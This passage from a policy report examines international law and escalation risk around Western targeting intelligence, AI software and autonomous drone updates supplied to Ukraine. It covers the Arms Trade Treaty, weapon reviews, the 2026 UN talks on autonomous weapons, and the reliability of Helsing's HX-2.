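Supporters of binding limits argue that urgency is a poor reason to skip checks, because AI can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that repeated tuning for one setting can make a model worse in others. Supporters also object to letting each supplier set its own limits, because those limits will differ. Austria warned at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that many different national approaches could undermine international law, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

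### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, the main global treaty on arms transfers, has been in force since 2014. Article 6 forbids states from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or their other treaty obligations. States must also refuse a transfer if they know at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed at civilians.

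If Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty does not rule out an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the recipient could use the arms to commit a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, and whether safeguards could reduce that risk. If an "overriding" risk remains, the state must refuse the export. The treaty does not define "overriding", so governments have considerable discretion. Its opening principles also recognise the right of self-defence, so it does not bar states in general from arming a country under attack.

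The treaty covers eight categories of hardware, from battle tanks to small arms, along with ammunition and some parts, but it does not mention software. A drone like the Hornet probably counts as a combat aircraft or a missile. The coordinates that Task Force Dragon sent from Wiesbaden are not arms, and neither is a login to a battle management system. Guidance software that a factory installs on a drone crosses the border as part of a weapon, but the treaty probably does not apply if the firm sends the same software later as a download.

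Britain and Germany are parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 told the UN that it did not intend to become a party. Russia never signed.

### Helping another state to break the law

Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, applies to any kind of help. It makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if the assisting state knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful had it committed the act itself. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law, which binds all states.

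If an American analyst sent Ukraine the location of a school that he knew was full of children and had no military use, and Ukraine shelled it, the United States would probably share responsibility. If he honestly mistook the school for a headquarters, Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility would not apply. Lawyers disagree about the cases in between. Some think it is enough for a supplier to know that its partner is likely to break the law, while others, with some support from the Commission's commentary, think the supplier must intend to help it do so. Whether such help makes the supplier a party to the conflict is a separate question.

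The second rule is the first article of the Geneva Conventions, which every state has accepted. It requires states to respect the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. The ICRC takes this to mean that states must not help others violate the Conventions and must do what they reasonably can to prevent violations. The United States disputes that there is a legal duty to prevent violations. Even without that duty, the rule covers more than weapons. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had encouraged violations by rebels in Nicaragua by giving them a manual.

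These rules may weigh more heavily on a supplier of software than on a supplier of shells. A firm that sends weekly updates and receives footage in return learns how its partner fights. The firm's government will find it hard to plead ignorance if it sees the reports, and it can also stop the next update.

### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds Ukraine, Russia, Britain and Germany. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons for its own forces as a matter of policy. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

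The point at which a changed weapon becomes a new one is less clear. An ICRC guide from 2006 says that states should review a weapon again after a modification. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), included a clause asking states to review any change with a significant impact on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records governments arguing over the clause on 2 September. Russia called the clause superfluous. New Zealand noted that a state might need a review just to find out whether a change was significant enough to require one. The United States suggested limiting the clause to changes that could make a system unlawful everywhere, or that substantially change where and when an army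 may use it.

Some firms reprogram their drones daily, and nobody can hold a full legal review every day, so there must be some threshold for requiring one. A state could approve a range of behaviour in advance and require a new review only when an update goes beyond it. An update that improves the tracker would usually stay within that range, but one that lets the drone attack without confirmation would not.

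### An update that lets a drone choose its target

Suppose a German firm has delivered 2,000 one-way attack drones to Ukraine. Each drone ranks the vehicles it sees, and an operator confirms one as the target. If the link fails before the operator confirms a target, the drone comes down in a field. In October the firm sends a software update, so nothing physical crosses the border. After the update, a drone that loses its link attacks the highest-ranked vehicle in view.

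Ukraine has to review the update under Article 36, because its forces are adopting what is in effect a new weapon. The reviewers need to know how often the program is wrong and where the army will use it. Suppose it flags 90 percent of military vehicles and, by mistake, 2 percent of civilian ones. Near the front, where 200 of every 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, it flags 180 military vehicles and 16 civilian ones, so about 8 percent of its possible targets are civilian. Farther back, where only 20 in 1,000 are military, it flags 18 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so more than half of its possible targets are civilian. A reviewer could hardly approve using it there. The law sets no percentage for its use near the front, but it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

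To review the product, Ukraine would need the firm's test results and perhaps its training data. Turkey said in Geneva that the experts' report should not oblige anyone to hand over source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. It is doubtful that Germany must also review the product, because Article 36 does not clearly cover a private firm's product that only a foreign army will use. If the firm were American, only Ukraine would have a treaty duty to review the product.

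Germany would have assessed the drones under the Arms Trade Treaty before exporting them, but the treaty probably does not require a licence for the update. Article 7 encourages a state to reassess an export when it learns something new, but the drones are already in Ukraine. National export law may still require a licence for the update.

The expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon would probably cover the updated drone. Before the group adopted its report, the chair said that the test was what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. By that test, the drone counts as autonomous even if it asks for confirmation whenever the link works. It also counts if the operator tells it to attack any truck on a stretch of road, but apparently not if he identifies one particular column and the drone picks a truck from it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the related argument that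 oversight should depend on behaviour, because a loitering munition may switch between human approval and AI control during its service.

If the drone loses its link and hits a bus, Ukraine is responsible for what its armed forces did, but a mistake is not automatically a violation. If its officers limited the drone to a road with little civilian traffic and had good reason to trust the program, they may not have broken any rule. If they sent it over a busy road without such limits, Ukraine has probably broken the law. A war crime is harder to prove, because the prosecution usually has to show that someone meant to attack civilians.

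Germany would probably not be responsible for the first such strike, since it could not have known the circumstances. If reports of similar strikes accumulated and it kept approving updates, that defence would be much weaker. The firm is not a state, so neither Article 16 nor the Arms Trade Treaty binds it directly, and the victims would have to rely on national courts. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) argues that developers are morally responsible for any use of their AI that they could reasonably foresee. It covers civilian products that end up in wars and deliberately excludes purpose-built weapons. But if the maker of a general language model should foresee its use on a battlefield, a drone maker should certainly foresee that a drone with no link will sometimes choose the wrong vehicle.

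Investigators might not be able to establish what happened. The drone destroyed itself, and without a link it could not transmit its sensor data. Investigators would have only the mission file and a copy of the software. Pakistan told the experts that investigations depend on systems being traceable and explainable, but the final report dropped both terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

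### The UN talks at the end of 2026

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterward whether to make it binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued existing law was sufficient. Because the convention works by consensus, either could block a treaty. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it.

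A majority of governments want binding rules, though the size of that majority depends on who is counting and what they count. Human Rights Watch put the number of states in favour of negotiations at 76 in September. In November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October.

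The experts' draft restricted transfers until the final week. The December 2025 version said that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully, with exceptions for training and countermeasures. On 2 September, Turkey, Israel and Russia asked the chair to delete the clause. Turkey argued that the law of war governs use, and that bans on making or transferring weapons belong in dedicated treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia said that a proper weapon review would already stop such a weapon. South Korea was willing to keep the restrictions on manufacturing and stockpiling but wanted those on acquisition and transfer removed.

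The chair removed the whole clause the next day. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the decision. When the chair presented the adopted report later in September, his summary listed no rule on transfers.

The clause would have changed little in Ukraine, because it covered only weapons with no lawful use, and an army could use the updated drone lawfully on some roads. Armenia made a proposal that would have mattered more, asking suppliers to assess whether a recipient might use an autonomous weapon for serious violations, and to prevent diversion to unauthorised users. Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires something close to this for hardware, but the chair's next draft did not include the proposal. India proposed a ban on transfers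 to terrorists and other non-state armed groups. None of these proposals would have covered intelligence, or targeting software that leaves the decision to a person, because the talks are only about autonomous weapons.

### Whether binding rules would disarm the victim

Eric Schmidt's worry about an "asymmetry of restraint" also applies to treaties. Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, so a treaty without it might stop German firms from supplying an update that Russian drones already had. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who favour regulation, acknowledge that governments may resist rules of their own for fear of losing an advantage. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a discouraging precedent. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, largely because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

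Supporters of binding rules reply that the law already binds Russia, including the duty to review new weapons, and that a new protocol would mostly spell out what existing law requires. Ireland told the experts that the law of war is "a floor, not a ceiling". Ireland and the ICRC pointed to the CCW's protocol on mines, which contains detailed technical requirements and which both Russia and the United States accepted. Russian forces have nevertheless mined large parts of Ukraine, so accepting it did not guarantee much restraint.

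Supporters have a better answer, which is that the rules would still let Ukraine receive intelligence, shared maps and terminal guidance to a target that a person has marked. Ukraine might lose drones that choose targets on their own, but many of the roads where it would use them run through occupied Ukraine, and the civilians on those roads are mostly Ukrainians.

The objection is therefore fairly strong against a ban on a whole class of weapons, which could prevent some Ukrainian strikes even if Russia ignored it. It is much weaker against a duty to review major updates, keep records and assess a transfer before approving it. These steps would take time, but a short delay can be worthwhile if they catch a serious fault.

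Supporters could also take the treaty out of the CCW, where one government can block it. When Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority a few days later. But a General Assembly vote does not oblige anyone to join, and more than a decade later the Arms Trade Treaty still binds neither the United States nor Russia.

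## Does supplying targeting and autonomy widen the war?

Vladimir Putin gave the fullest statement of Russia's position on 12 September 2024, while Britain and the United States were deciding whether to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia. He said that permission would make NATO countries "parties to the war in Ukraine", according to the Kremlin text in the Commonwealth Institute's *Putin verbatim*. He argued that Ukraine lacked the necessary satellites and would have to use NATO's, and that only NATO personnel could load the missiles' flight plans. Ukraine was already hitting Russia with drones, he added, but using Western missiles was "a completely different story".

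Russian officials had made similar claims since 2022. In September of that year, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that supplying longer-range American missiles would make the United States "a direct party to the conflict" (Ukrainian News, *Russia Declares That U.S. Will Become "Party To Conflict"*). After Ukraine fired such missiles into Russia in November 2024, the Russian diplomat Buyakevich told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that Russia was entitled to attack the military facilities of the countries that had allowed the strikes (*On the escalatory steps in the Ukrainian conflict*, 2024).

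By 2026 Russian officials were no longer treating drones as a separate matter. On 15 April the defence ministry published the addresses of 11 European branches of Ukrainian drone firms and 10 foreign component makers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry publishes list of European drone manufacturers* (2026). Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, called the list a register of "potential legitimate targets" in a post quoted by Euronews (2026). In August the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the United States was deeply involved in strikes on Russia, partly through intelligence, and that he had sent the State Department a list of questions about this (Reuters, *Russia accuses US of helping Ukraine strike its territory*, 2026).

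Germany became the next target of these complaints in early December. The broadcaster WDR reported that German intelligence planned to give Ukraine the coordinates of targets in Russia and send specialists to Ukrainian drone units, according to RBC's *WDR узнал о планах разведки ФРГ передавать ВСУ координаты целей в России* (2026). The Kremlin replied that Germany was increasing its direct involvement, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Kremlin Rips Germany’s 'Hostile' Plan to Hand Over Targeting Info on Russia* (2026).

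### When sharing makes a supplier a party to the conflict

Under the Geneva Conventions, whether a country is a party to the conflict depends on what it does, not on what Russia or anyone else calls it. Sending weapons is not enough. Grignon (2025), in *"Co-belligerency" or when does a State become a party*, concludes that arms transfers have not made Ukraine's supporters parties, and few Western lawyers disagree. Sharing intelligence is a harder case because no treaty explains how much help makes a country a party.

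The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood proposed in 2008 that support counts if it is closely related in space and time to the harm done to the enemy. He thought intelligence never met that standard. The American scholar Michael Schmitt accepts the standard but sees no reason to exempt intelligence from it. In Lieber Institute's *Are We at War?* (2022), he suggests asking four questions:

- Did the supplier intend to contribute to a specific operation, or to frustrate one by the enemy?
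- How much did its help benefit that operation?
- How integral was the help to it?
- How soon did the partner use it?

Under this test, telling Ukraine how Russia had arranged its forces in the east would not make the United States a party to the conflict, but giving the precise location of a target for Ukraine to attack would. Schmitt gives the *Moskva* as a borderline case. If the Americans identified the ship without meaning to help Ukraine sink it, they did not become a party, even though Ukraine used the information to do so.

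Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024), in *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, reduce the test for whether a supplier becomes a co-party to two conditions. Its acts must be directly connected to hostilities, and it must coordinate with the partner against a common enemy. The supplier must also know how the partner is using its help. Sharing routine intelligence under a standing agreement fails the first condition, as does teaching soldiers to use a weapon. Locating and verifying a specific target can satisfy both, because that work is already part of the attack, and so can helping to plan a particular operation. Sending the data in real time strengthens the case that the supplier is a co-party but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

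The published accounts of Task Force Dragon suggest that it probably met both tests in 2022, since its officers picked out individual targets for Ukraine to hit. Schmitt was more cautious at the time because few facts were public and states had not agreed on a test. He wrote that the suppliers had "arguably" become parties. States still have not agreed on a test, and Orakhelashvili, in *Legal arguments and political cost*, disputes the weight that Wentker and colleagues put on the idea of a co-party.

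Under these tests, supplying a drone that chooses its own target is legally closer to supplying rifles, even though such drones sit at the top of the ladder of involvement because the supplier's program does the most. The supplier provides a general capability, and the Ukrainian crew decides where and when to use it, often without the supplier knowing. An analyst who emails one set of coordinates is therefore more directly connected to a strike than a firm whose software picked a thousand targets. Because a firm is not a state, someone would also have to show that its acts count as its government's. The legal position would change if the firm's engineers helped plan particular raids on a government's behalf.

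Being a party to the war would also matter less than Putin implied. Ukraine's suppliers may lawfully help it defend itself, and Wentker and colleagues point out that there is no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. Russia would therefore have no right to attack Germany or the United States even if both were parties. Their soldiers' status under the law of war would change, however. American officers in Wiesbaden would become combatants, and a Russian pilot who bombed their headquarters would not commit a war crime just by targeting them, although Russia's decision to send him would still be illegal.

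### What Russia threatened and what it did

Russia attacked Ukraine without a legal right to and may do the same to a supplier, so its behaviour is a better guide to the risk than the law. "Widening" can mean an attack on a supplier, the use of a nuclear weapon, or heavier attacks inside Ukraine. The table lists the main increases in support alongside Russia's threats and actions in the same period. The timing does not prove that one caused the other.

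| Support | Russian threats around that time | Russian actions around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022: locations of Russian forces and headquarters | Strikes on "decision-making centres" in Kyiv, even with Western advisers there | A simulated launch of nuclear-capable missiles near the EU's borders |
| Summer 2022: HIMARS rockets | Longer-range missiles would make the United States a party | From October, mass strikes on Ukraine's power grid, which Putin linked to an explosion on the Crimean bridge |
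| 2023: British and French missiles used in Crimea | Immediate strikes on decision-making centres in Ukraine | More strikes on Ukraine, none on Britain or France |
| Spring 2024: coordinates and American weapons for use just inside Russia | Strikes on British military sites in Ukraine and beyond | An exercise with tactical nuclear weapons |
| November 2024: long-range missiles fired into Russia | NATO would be at war with Russia | A revised nuclear doctrine, and the Oreshnik strike on Dnipro |
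| From summer 2025: help with strikes on Russian energy sites | A right to hit military sites of countries whose weapons Ukraine uses on Russia | In April 2026, publication of drone makers' addresses |

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Defence Ministry threatens to strike Kyiv* (2022) reports the threat about advisers, and Financial News' *Russia Claims Right to Use Force Against Countries Aiding Ukraine* (2025) reports Russia's claimed right to hit suppliers' military sites.

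The events of November 2024 are the best evidence that increasing support can provoke Russia. American media reported on 17 November that Washington had authorised Ukrainian missile strikes inside Russia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Putin claims Russia can now strike countries that allowed attacks* (2024). Two days later Ukraine fired the first missiles, and Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. It allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that poses a "critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, whereas the old doctrine required a threat to the existence of the Russian state. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear country's support as a joint attack by both, which could describe almost any Ukrainian strike that relied on American intelligence. But Putin had announced these changes in September, so he probably meant them to prevent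 the authorisation as much as to respond to it.

The Oreshnik launch followed on 21 November. The Moscow Times (2024) quotes Putin as calling it a response to "NATO's aggressive actions against Russia". But the missile carried no nuclear warhead, it hit a factory in Ukraine, and Russia notified the United States shortly beforehand. The launch did not stop the strikes. Buyakevich complained that Ukraine had fired American missiles at the Kursk region again on 23 and 25 November. He said three had reached their targets and Russia was preparing to retaliate. When Russia launched a second Oreshnik in January 2026, its defence ministry instead cited an alleged Ukrainian drone attack on one of Putin's residences.

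Simon Saradzhyan had predicted part of this two months earlier. In Russia Matters' *Does Western Help With Missile Targeting Cross Putin’s Red Line*, he noted that Ukraine had used Western satellite data since 2022 and had fired British Storm Shadow missiles at Crimea, which Russia claims, since 2023. If Ukrainians really could not program those missiles, Western specialists must have been doing it for over a year without provoking the response Putin was now threatening. Saradzhyan concluded that Putin would react to damage inside Russia rather than to who supplied the data.

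American help with Ukrainian strikes on Russian energy sites is a good test of that idea. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the help had begun that summer and covered drone routes, altitude and timing (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Intelligence Helps Ukraine Strike Russian Energy Infrastructure*, 2025). A US official said Ukraine chose the targets and Washington then described their weak points (The Kathmandu Post, *US intelligence helps Ukraine target Russian energy infrastructure*, 2025). Washington also asked its NATO allies to provide similar intelligence (Reuters, *U.S. to give Ukraine intelligence on long-range energy targets in Russia*, 2025).

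Legally, this was deeper involvement than authorising the missiles, because it meant planning particular attacks. In July 2026 the Financial Times also reported that American and French intelligence had helped Ukraine to map Russia's air defences and fly drones around them to refineries. Oleg Ivanov, a military expert, wrote in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that this confirmed the two countries' direct participation. Yet Russia's public response was milder than in November 2024. It was mainly accusations, Lavrov's questions and his promise to destroy more Western supplies. The degree of involvement alone therefore does not predict Russia's reaction, and damage does not fully explain it either, since the refinery strikes hurt Russia a good deal. Putin may also have wanted to stay on good terms with Trump.

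Some of Russia's threats have become weaker. In 2022 Zakharova said that the United States would become a party to the war if it supplied Ukraine with longer-range missiles. In August 2026, when Turkey was preparing to send Ukraine 70 American ATACMS, which are missiles of that kind, she warned only of "serious damage to our bilateral relations" (The Kyiv Independent's *Russia threatens 'serious damage' to relations with US, Turkey*). Other threats recur almost unchanged. Twelve days after the ATACMS warning, she said that British military facilities in Ukraine and "beyond its borders" could become targets (European Pravda's *Russia threatens UK with strikes on military targets* (2026)), as Russia had told the British ambassador in May 2024.

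If Russia threatens its opponents after nearly every step, a new threat is weak evidence of what it will do. The CIA's director, William Burns, warned in September 2024 against being swayed by routine nuclear threats, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 8, 2024* (2024). But Russia's public threats were also a poor guide to the danger in the autumn of 2022, when its forces were losing ground. Burns said at the same event that there had been a genuine risk then of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon.

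### Why the record leaves the risk open

The record is strong evidence against targeting help quickly bringing a Russian attack on the supplier, but much weaker evidence against a small chance of disaster. If each of the six steps in the table had carried a 10 percent chance of war between Russia and NATO, the chance of avoiding war through all six would still have been about 53 percent (0.9 to the sixth power). Ukraine's suppliers would have to take about 300 comparable steps without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk per step is below 1 percent.

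Washington, for one, withheld some kinds of help because it feared Russia's reaction. If it judged the danger well, the steps it took were safer than the ones it refused, so their safe outcome is weak evidence of what would have happened without limits.

Near misses provide a little evidence about whether this support widens a war, because they are more common than disasters. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation of a technical fault, but the BBC reported a year later that the pilot had thought he had permission to fire. The aircraft could carry up to 30 people. Killing those on board would not necessarily have started a wider war, but it would have tested both governments far more severely than any speech by Medvedev. The incident suggests that collecting intelligence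 near the fighting may be riskier than passing it on.

It is also unclear whether Russia has already widened the war in less open ways. European governments blame Russian intelligence for arson attacks and for incendiary parcels that caught fire at shipping centres in Leipzig and Birmingham in July 2024. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. Russia denies the sabotage and says it did not aim the drones at Poland. If Russia was responsible, it may have been retaliating for targeting help, but it may equally have been responding to weapons deliveries or sanctions, or trying to frighten voters. Czech authorities hold Russian military intelligence responsible for explosions at an arms depot in 2014, eight years before Task Force Dragon existed, so at least some sabotage had other causes.

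### A model of how smaller wars spread

A longer history might make up for the short record in Ukraine. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look for one in the Cold War, when the superpowers armed opposing sides in dozens of wars. They break the path from a smaller war to a war between great powers into a product:

risk = rate of smaller wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

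Here involvement is the chance that great powers back opposing sides, escalation is the chance that their backing creates pressure towards a direct clash, and de-escalation is the chance that they defuse that pressure. In Ukraine the war and the involvement have already happened, so only escalation and de-escalation are uncertain. Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers on them. For illustration, if a given step has a 30 percent chance of creating serious pressure and the two sides defuse it 97 percent of the time, the risk of a direct clash is 0.9 percent (0.3 × 0.03). If AI raised the chance of serious pressure to 36 percent and lowered the chance of defusing it to 96 percent, the risk would be about 1.4 percent. That is an increase of about half a percentage point, which makes a direct clash 60 percent more likely.

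A second formula, for slower effects, multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises, and the share that end in war, by an "instability effect". A value of 1 means smaller wars change nothing, and a higher value means they make relations between the great powers more dangerous. Smaller wars could do this by speeding up an arms race, for example, and the paper cites the exchange of military lessons and components among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea since 2022. A supplier could contribute to this danger even if none of its own steps provoked Russia.

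No proxy war of the Cold War became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that this reflects good management more than low risk. Leaders had hours to decide, practised channels of communication, shared ideas about nuclear red lines, and enough distance to disown their partners' actions. As evidence of the danger, they cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, and a study in which great powers' promises to defend allies failed to prevent escalation in 41 percent of 58 cases.

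This evidence supports their explanation only indirectly. A false alarm at a radar station shows that nuclear war could have started by accident, but it is weak evidence of the danger from arming a partner. The record of zero also depends on counting only the two superpowers. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea for more than two years, and Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones there. A supplier's war can therefore draw in another major power, though both superpowers chose to keep the Soviet role quiet and the fighting stayed in Korea.

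Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that AI will make this path more dangerous. Autonomous weapons might attack a great power's forces by mistake, faster decisions would leave less time for diplomacy, and shared surveillance would draw suppliers in more deeply. But AI could also improve early warning, and the deniability of proxy forces might continue to keep conflicts from escalating. They call the size of the effect "uncertain and possibly small" and warn that their probabilities cover only its direction. Their conclusion is reasonable given their evidence, but it gives a government little help in deciding whether to send a particular update to Ukraine.

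### How much of the risk comes from AI

Most of what Russia has objected to would exist without AI. Putin's 2024 argument was about satellites, missile range and the people who program flight plans. If officers in Wiesbaden had found every target by eye and passed on the coordinates, Russia would have had the same complaint. Russia reacted most sharply to permission to fire a small number of conventional missiles, and less to the far larger flow of points of interest that Maven helped produce, almost all of which were in occupied Ukraine at first.

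AI lets a supplier help more, because software like Maven can search far more images for targets than analysts could by eye. If each strike carries a tiny risk of provoking Russia, more strikes mean more risk. Better route planning may also let cheap drones do the kind of damage inside Russia that once required Western missiles. If Saradzhyan is right that damage is what matters, this is the most plausible way for AI to widen the war. The same would be true of software that Ukraine wrote itself.

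Autonomy could also reduce the danger. A drone that navigates and aims by itself needs less live help from foreign officers, which weakens Russia's claim that they are taking part. It may also be less likely to stray into another country. In March 2026 Ukrainian drones bound for Russian oil ports strayed into Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia. Zakharova accused the three countries of letting Ukraine use their airspace, which they denied, and said they would have to "deal with the consequences" if they ignored Russia's warning (Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026)). Navigation by terrain images is meant to keep jammed drones on course. But a stray drone that could also choose its own target might attack a truck in Latvia instead of crashing.

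The record so far does not support the fear that machines will escalate faster than people can intervene. In November 2024, four days passed between the reports of American permission and the Oreshnik strike, and leaders on both sides made the important decisions. Machine speed would matter more if autonomous weapons from Russia and a NATO country operated close together, for instance over the Black Sea.

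### What evidence would settle it

Russian records would be the most useful evidence. If minutes of Russia's Security Council meetings showed that Putin considered attacking a supplier after a particular step, and why he decided against it, historians could tell whether the supplier had been lucky or Russia had been willing to tolerate the step. As a precedent, Americans learned in 1992 from Russian participants in the Cuban missile crisis that Soviet forces on the island had possessed tactical nuclear weapons, which made an invasion look much more dangerous in hindsight than it had in 1962. Such records may not become available for decades, if ever.

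Evidence about sabotage could come sooner, from trials and intercepted orders that show why someone chose a target. Researchers could also check whether countries that share targeting data suffer more attacks than those that send similar amounts of weapons without it. The German plan offers such a comparison. If attacks rise in Germany after the coordinate sharing begins, but not in neighbouring countries, that could be evidence of a link. Even then, Russia has other reasons to single out Germany, including that it is one of Ukraine's largest weapons suppliers.

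To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need strike records showing which targets software found, how many of those targets human analysts would have missed, and which strikes Russian leaders discussed. The American and Ukrainian armed forces probably hold much of the information about targets, but only Moscow has the information about its leaders' discussions.

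## Does combat use make immature systems reliable?

People who want to supply Ukraine quickly accept that new drones will fail at first. They argue that engineers working with front-line units find and fix faults sooner than a testing office could. The HX-2, an attack drone that the German firm Helsing makes for Ukraine with German money, is the best-documented test of this argument, because German and Ukrainian government documents reached the press and Helsing responded publicly.

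### The HX-2 in Ukraine

In July 2025 Helsing told journalists that the HX-2 would complete its qualification for Ukraine within weeks, Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict*. Four months later an internal presentation at the German defence ministry described serious problems with the drone. Bloomberg saw the slides, dated 20 November, and spoke to five people who knew how the drones performed. According to Kyiv Post's summary of Bloomberg's report, only 25 percent of the HX-2s launched in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment.

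The HX-2 and Helsing's older HF-1 were both supposed to have three AI functions: terminal guidance, guidance on the way to the target area, and visual target acquisition, which finds a target in the camera image. Kyiv Post writes that the drones lacked the components for all three. Kutielieva and Balachuk, in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, write that only some of the components were missing. They also cite three of Bloomberg's sources, who said that jamming near the front was cutting the drones' links to their operators. Helsing had designed the HX-2 to keep working without a continuous link, so the crews most needed the software that was missing.

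A second document, which Ukraine sent to the German ministry, said the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 cases, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt. The document attributed the failures mainly to technical faults, such as unstable video, weak target acquisition and stiff touch controls that led operators into risky manoeuvres. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* adds that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly dangerously close to identify a target.

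Defence24 blames Russian jamming for the low hit rate, but POLITICO, in a report reprinted in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), says most failures had nothing to do with Russian countermeasures. The two explanations may overlap, because a crew whose video breaks up cannot always tell whether a weak radio or a jammer is the cause.

Helsing rejected most of this, saying that it did not know of the presentation and that the launch failure rate was wrong. The German ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the slides. In a statement on 19 January, Helsing (2026) said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted to order the HX-2 and that the unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. It also claimed hit rates at or near 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

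Helsing told POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for a reliable judgement. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to the company's own statement that the drone had been "successfully tested in frontline operations". The launch failures may also have been less serious than they sound. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult, which engineers can fix without changing the drone.

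### What five hits in 14 can show

The HX-2's five hits in 14 give a hit rate of 35.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 61 percent. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. Because the interval is so wide, Helsing is right that the sample cannot give an accurate hit rate.

The sample is large enough, however, to show that the drone was doing worse at the front than in trials. If the HX-2 hit 90 percent of the time, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 flights would be about one in 800,000. Even a drone that hit 70 percent of the time would do this badly in fewer than one in 100 sets of 14 flights. These calculations treat each flight as independent. If a faulty batch or a week of bad weather spoiled several flights, the evidence is weaker and the interval should be wider.

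It is also unclear how the two documents' figures relate. A quarter of 14 is 3.5, fewer than the five hits, so the Ukrainian count probably either left out drones that never took off or came from different tests. If it left them out and both rates applied at the same time, a unit would have used about 11 drones per hit (1 ÷ (0.25 × 0.36)).

### What happened next

In the spring of 2026 the HX-2 was working better but was still unreliable. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a mission near Pokrovsk on which the motor failed to start at first. The drone took off on the second attempt, but clouds moved in, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew gave up. On its next deployment, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The pilot said that the HX-2 could identify targets by itself and continue on its own once he had confirmed one, so Helsing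 had evidently installed at least some of the missing functions by then. He said it still couldn't tell whether a target was already destroyed.

Soldiers of the 59th Brigade gave a much higher success rate, about 80 percent of launched drones, in a film by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, according to draftidf.co.il's summary, *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. They gave no count of drones, and their figure excludes any that failed to leave the catapult.

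*Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence industry source who told Janes in October that demand for the drone was growing among units near the Russian border, where Starlink is unavailable. The source said Ukrainian forces had flown "thousands of missions" with the HX-2 since October 2025. In January, though, Helsing had counted a few dozen missions at most, and it later told DW that the drone had still not flown enough at the front to be assessed. If all three statements are true, crews flew nearly all of those missions in the second half of the period.

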